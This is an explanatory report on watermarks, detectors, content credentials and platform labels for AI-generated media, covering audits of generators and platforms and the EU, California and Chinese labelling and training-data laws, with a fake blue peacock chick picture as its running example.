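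A text with 130 green words out of 200 has a z-score of 4.2, and fewer than one unmarked text in 50,000 would score that high by chance. A text with 13 out of 20 has the same proportion but a z-score of only 1.3, which about one unmarked text in eight would reach. Detecting a watermark therefore requires a fairly long text. Rewording the text weakens the watermark by replacing green words.

An image has far more room for a watermark than a paragraph does. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) compares methods and lists the image version of SynthID, Google's watermark, as surviving more than 99% of common edits, and the text version as only moderately robust.

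Detecting a watermark is strong evidence that a generator using that watermark produced or edited the picture, but it doesn't show how much of the picture AI changed. If someone retouches a real photograph of an oriole with Gemini, the result may carry the same mark as a picture of an oriole generated entirely by Gemini.

A detector finds only the watermark it was built for, so a negative result from Google's tool doesn't rule out other companies' generators. This limitation matters less as companies adopt the same watermark. In September 2026, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues found Google's SynthID watermark in files from OpenAI and the video company Runway as well as in Google's own (*Drowning in AI Slop*, 2026). Companies also have to decide who may use their detectors. Unless a detector is public, fact-checkers and search engines depend on the company to look for the mark.

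### Detection after the fact

Detection after the fact needs nothing from the person or company that made the picture, so it can work on pictures whose generator added no mark. Developers train a program on real and generated pictures until it learns statistical differences between them, then use it to score new ones. The score is an estimate, and the program can't reliably trace a picture to its maker.

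Snopes ran the blue "baby peacock" through a detector from the company Hive, which gave a 99.8% chance that AI had generated it. That number is the program's score for one picture, and it doesn't measure how often the program is right. As with human viewers, the reliability of a flag also depends on how common generated pictures are:

share of flagged pictures that are generated = (share generated × sensitivity) / (share generated × sensitivity + share real × (1 − specificity))

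If a tenth of the pictures in a set of search results were generated, a hypothetical detector with 95% sensitivity and 99% specificity would be correct in about 91% of its flags. In an archive of bird photographs where one in 1,000 was generated, only about 9% of its flags would be correct. For the blue chick, the AI label in Adobe's library was better evidence than the detection score.

Compression and resizing can blur the traces that a detector relies on, and a new generator may leave different ones. Dolezal and colleagues point out that some text is too short to classify and that detectors may become less reliable. They suggest using signed records to verify human origin instead, and having search engines reward content verified this way.

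Better generators would not make signatures less reliable. But a person can sign an article that a chatbot wrote, so a signature on text is better evidence of who takes responsibility for it than of who wrote it. Rewarding signed pages in rankings would also disadvantage people who lack signing tools, such as a bird keeper with an old camera and a simple website. C2PA says it does not intend to create such a two-tier system.

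### The blue chick from library to corpus

The picture of the blue chick already had an AI label in Adobe's stock library, so visitors there would have learned nothing new from a credential, a watermark or a detector. A credential would have helped after someone downloaded the picture, because it would have been inside the file.

The credential would probably not have survived being reposted on X. A watermark might have, but Google didn't launch SynthID until August 2023, four months after the post, and Snopes doesn't name the picture's generator. The same picture made with Gemini today would be more likely to be labelled. In the September 2026 test by Rijsbosch and colleagues, X labelled both Gemini files they uploaded. A detector doesn't need a mark, so one could have examined the original post, but no platform is known to have labelled it that way.

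A fingerprint might have been the most useful tool for tracing the picture in 2023. If Adobe had stored a fingerprint of the labelled original and shared its database, X could have consulted the database and matched the repost to the original.

In Google's image results, a label based on metadata would have appeared only on copies that still had the metadata. A watermark or detector could have covered more copies, including those in articles debunking the picture, where an AI label would have been correct and helpful. A detector would also have flagged some photographs of real chicks.

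A picture's metadata is useful in a training corpus only if someone has kept it. LAION's dataset, for example, has no field for a picture's origin. A developer who downloads the file gets any credential that the website left in it, but loses the credential by resizing the picture and saving only the pixels. The developer could still check the pixels for a watermark, and some image developers already run detectors. Any method that identified this picture's origin would have been enough to remove it from the corpus.

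### How many generators mark their output

In the 2025 study, Rijsbosch and colleagues made at least two pictures with each of 50 popular image generators. They inspected the metadata, ran the available watermark detectors, and read the documentation and any public code. They found machine-readable marks for 19 of the 50 generators (38%), though some marked only some of their pictures. Twelve generators used metadata, five of them in C2PA's format, and eight used an invisible watermark, including one that used both methods.

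Marking was most common among companies that ran their own models, at eight out of ten. It was much rarer among services built on other companies' models:

| Type of generator | Tested | Machine-readable marks found |
|---|---|---|
| Company runs its own model | 10 | 8 |
| Service uses another company's model through a paid connection | 15 | 6 |
| Openly available on the model-sharing site Hugging Face | 10 | 2 |
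| Service uses another company's model under its own brand | 15 | 3 |

Stability AI and Black Forest Labs use watermarks, but the team could not find them in many of the services built on their models. The watermark can be a separate step in the software, so services that use the model don't automatically include it. The 38% figure may be slightly too low, because outsiders can't detect a secret watermark that a company's documentation doesn't mention.

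Nine of the 50 generators (18%) put a visible AI label on their pictures, and five of those let users remove it, for example by paying. The paper's abstract gives this share as 8%, which doesn't match its results. The generator from Freepik, the source of Google's false mushroom picture, had neither a machine-readable mark nor a visible label.

The 2026 audit had better results. Rijsbosch and colleagues made 17 pictures and videos with ten widely used tools and found machine-readable marks in 15 of them. The other two came from Luma, which added only a visible watermark. Marking may have become more common as new laws approached, but the two results don't show by how much, because the 2026 audit covered only leading tools and left out most of the small services that did badly in 2025.

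### How many platforms keep and show the marks

In October 2025, the publication Indicator uploaded AI-generated pictures and videos to five platforms, which labelled 169 of the 516 posts, about a third. Indicator repeated the audit in March 2026 with more than 200 items from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. In September, Rijsbosch and colleagues uploaded their 17 files to four platforms, though they uploaded only the eight videos to YouTube.

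| Platform | Labelled in March 2026 | Labelled in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% | Not tested |
| Pinterest | 67% | Not tested |
| YouTube | About 50% | 63% (5 of 8) |
| TikTok | About a third | 59% (10 of 17) |
| X | Not tested | 41% (7 of 17) |
| Instagram | 14% (15 of 105 pictures) | 82% (14 of 17) |

Instagram's improvement doesn't seem to come only from the choice of tools. In September it labelled all five files from Google, Meta and OpenAI, the companies whose tools Indicator had used. But five files from one account are weak evidence, and Indicator found that labelling also depended on the upload device.

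Platforms miss some marks because companies use different formats. According to IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, Meta AI signals AI content through a metadata field that IPTC defined. In March, Instagram, which Meta owns, recognized this signal in some pictures where LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube missed it. A shared format doesn't guarantee a label. In September, Google's and OpenAI's files both carried valid C2PA credentials, but TikTok labelled only Google's.

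YouTube also detects generated content after the fact, using an internal system it introduced in May 2026. This may explain why it labelled the Luma video, which had no machine-readable mark. Creators can remove labels that this system has added, but not labels based on more reliable signals. This is a sensible way to treat weaker evidence, although it also lets dishonest creators remove correct labels.

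Rijsbosch and colleagues then downloaded what they could of the uploaded files and found that the platforms had removed most of the metadata. The marks that Google's and OpenAI's own tools detect seemed to survive. TikTok was the only platform that consistently added a machine-readable signal to posts it had labelled, so another website could in principle read TikTok's label.

The platforms labelled AI-generated content less often in ordinary posts than in the test uploads. The same team searched the four platforms for subjects such as war, floods and Donald Trump, and three experts examined a sample of 400 posts. They identified 43 deepfakes, meaning generated or manipulated images and videos that could pass for real. Only 14 of these, or 33%, had a platform label. The experts counted only fakes they could recognize. In the wider sample of 500, the platforms had labelled five posts that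 the experts had not classified as AI-made, so labels can identify fakes that a careful viewer misses.

A label can also be easy to overlook. Across more than 10,000 posts, 60% of Instagram's AI labels and 82% of YouTube's were directly visible. Users had to open the post's description to see the rest.

### What a missing mark means

Let g be the share of pictures that are generated, and m the share of those that still have a readable mark. If real photographs never carry an AI mark, then:

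share of unmarked pictures that are generated = g(1 − m) / (1 − gm)

Suppose half of the pictures on some subject are generated and 30% of those still have a mark. Finding no mark on a picture then only lowers the chance that it is generated from 50% to 41%. If 95% of generated pictures kept their marks, the chance would fall to about 5%. Actual rates are far below 95%, and people who want to deceive would have the strongest reason to use a generator that adds no mark.

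At present, a missing mark is no evidence that a picture is real. It isn't evidence of a fake either, because most genuine photographs have no credential. In October 2023, Leica began selling the first consumer camera that could attach one, so older photographs of peacock chicks were taken without them. C2PA answers "Maybe" when asked whether people should distrust media without credentials. *From Forensics to Ecosystems* argues that a missing credential would become suspicious only if real and generated content both routinely carried credentials and websites preserved them.

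More labelling could also make unlabelled fakes more convincing. Rijsbosch and colleagues cite studies in which people were more likely to believe misleading AI content when it had no label, and less likely to believe true claims illustrated with labelled AI content.

### Filters and labels in search engines

When DuckDuckGo launched its optional filter for AI images, it said that the filter used public blocklists of websites and would not catch everything. Like Kagi's demotion of whole websites, the filter is likely to miss an AI-generated image of a blue chick posted on an ordinary bird forum.

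*AI Watermarking* (2026) notes that Google has said it will use C2PA metadata to show which images in search results are AI-generated. Google also introduced a panel on how an advertisement was made across Search, YouTube and its Discover feed on 9 July 2026, according to Compare the Cloud's *Seven platforms, one rule*. The panel applies only to advertising, so it wouldn't help with an ordinary picture of a chick.

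Digital Camera World's *Google Images may soon become a problem for photographers* reports that Google's stated policy is not to penalize AI images in its rankings, and that Google offers no way to opt out of them. The article says that real photographs still dominate most searches, but its screenshot of a Google search for "baby peacock" prominently shows an image it describes as almost certainly AI-generated. The article appeared after DuckDuckGo introduced its filter, which suggests that the problem continued after the publicity of 2024.

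Nobody appears to have published a systematic test of these filters and labels. DuckDuckGo's demonstration used a search where the fakes were easy to spot. A fair test would also count how many real photographs each filter hides, since a filter could remove every fake by removing every picture.

### Marking laws and training-data laws

Some laws require companies to mark generated content, while others require developers to disclose what they trained their models on. The main rules, as of December 2026, are:

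| Rule | Subject | Applies from | Must search engines look for marks? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Marking output and disclosing deepfakes | 2 August 2026, or 2 December for marking by older generators | No |
| EU AI Act, Article 53 | Summary of training data | 2 August 2025, or 2 August 2027 for older models | No |
| California AI Transparency Act, generators | Marking output | 2 August 2026 | No |
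| California AI Transparency Act, large platforms | Reading and keeping marks | 1 January 2027 | Yes |
| California's AB 2013 | Summary of training data | 1 January 2026 | No |
| China's labelling measures | Marking output and reading marks | 1 September 2025 | Not explicitly |

None of these rules requires the builder of a training corpus to look for marks.

#### The European Union

Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires companies that provide generators to mark generated images, audio, video and text in a machine-readable way. The Act's transparency duties apply from 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026). The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) explains that companies whose generators were already on the market by then had until 2 December to add the marks. An amending law, the European Union's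 *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), granted this extension. The Commission's code of practice offers companies practical steps for complying, but signing it is voluntary.

People and companies that use AI to make deepfakes must also disclose it, unless they act in a purely personal capacity. According to Rijsbosch and colleagues' summary of the Commission's July 2026 guidelines, a realistic picture counts as a deepfake if it resembles something that could plausibly exist. That generally excludes dragons, but a picture of a blue chick might well count, because a small blue bird looks plausible. Somebody who posts the picture for fun would probably be exempt, but a company that uses it to advertise a farm visit would not.

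A separate EU law, the Digital Services Act, requires search engines and platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess and reduce risks to society. It lists prominent labels on deepfakes as one possible measure. Regulators can use the law to press Google to label election fakes, for example, but few would treat a misleading picture of a chick as a risk to society. The law creates no general duty to check every image for a mark.

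#### California

California's AI Transparency Act requires providers of AI generators to include hidden disclosures in their output and offer a free tool for detecting it. According to the law firm Orrick (2025), an amendment, AB 853, moved the start date from January to 2 August 2026. Another amendment, SB 1000, took effect on 30 September. It extended the Act to generators with fewer than a million monthly users and rewrote several of the providers' duties, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026). In August, before SB 1000 took effect, Indicator found detectors for six of 13 companies and fooled all but one of the detectors.

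AB 853 also added the clearest duty for search engines. Its definition of a large online platform includes stand-alone search engines, according to a California Legislature analysis, and the threshold is two million monthly users. From 1 January 2027, these platforms must detect provenance data in the content they distribute and let users inspect it (Counsel Stack, *California § 22757.3.1*). They also must not knowingly remove the data if keeping it is technically feasible (Public.Law, *Business and Professions Code section 22757.3.1*). The penalty is $5,000 per violation (AGORA, *California AB 853 (California AI Transparency Act)*).

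If Google finds a copy of the blue chick picture with a credential still attached, the law will probably require Google to show the credential from January. It wouldn't require Google to rank the picture lower or to run a detector on a copy without a credential. It may be unclear how the duty applies to thumbnails, which search engines make by shrinking the original.

The law covers only data that follows widely adopted specifications from an established standards body. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* points out that C2PA's specification is not a government or international standard, so a company might dispute whether it qualifies, although the law's supporters clearly hoped to cover this kind of data. SynthID is a company's own technology and fits the wording less well. The law could therefore require search engines to read C2PA data, which copying usually destroys, but not SynthID,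 which survived in the September test.

Other California rules are meant to put marks in more files. From 2027, websites that offer generators for download may not knowingly supply ones that don't add the required disclosures, according to Mayer Brown (2025). This could lead more openly available generators to mark their output, which most did not do in 2025. From 2028, new cameras must embed a hidden disclosure by default, according to a California Assembly committee analysis. That should make it easier to provide evidence of where real photographs came from.

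#### China

China's labelling measures require services to visibly label generated content that could mislead people and to record its origin in the file's metadata. Platforms that spread content must check that metadata and tell users when it identifies a file as AI-generated. If the metadata is missing but the user declares the file AI-made or the platform finds other signs of AI, the platform must add a more cautious label. China's rules are broader than California's because platforms must also act on some unmarked files. The measures don't name search engines, so it is less clear whether they cover a page of image results.

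#### Training data

Article 53 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of the content they trained on. The Commission's template covers the main datasets, the most heavily used web domains, and whether developers generated data for training. California's AB 2013 requires a high-level description of the datasets, including whether the developer used synthetic data.

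These summaries could show that a model trained on a stock library that is half AI images, or on a site known for AI-written articles. But they describe datasets and domains rather than individual pages, and their questions about synthetic data mainly cover material that developers made or used on purpose. A developer could answer all of them accurately without knowing whether the image of the blue chick is in the training data.
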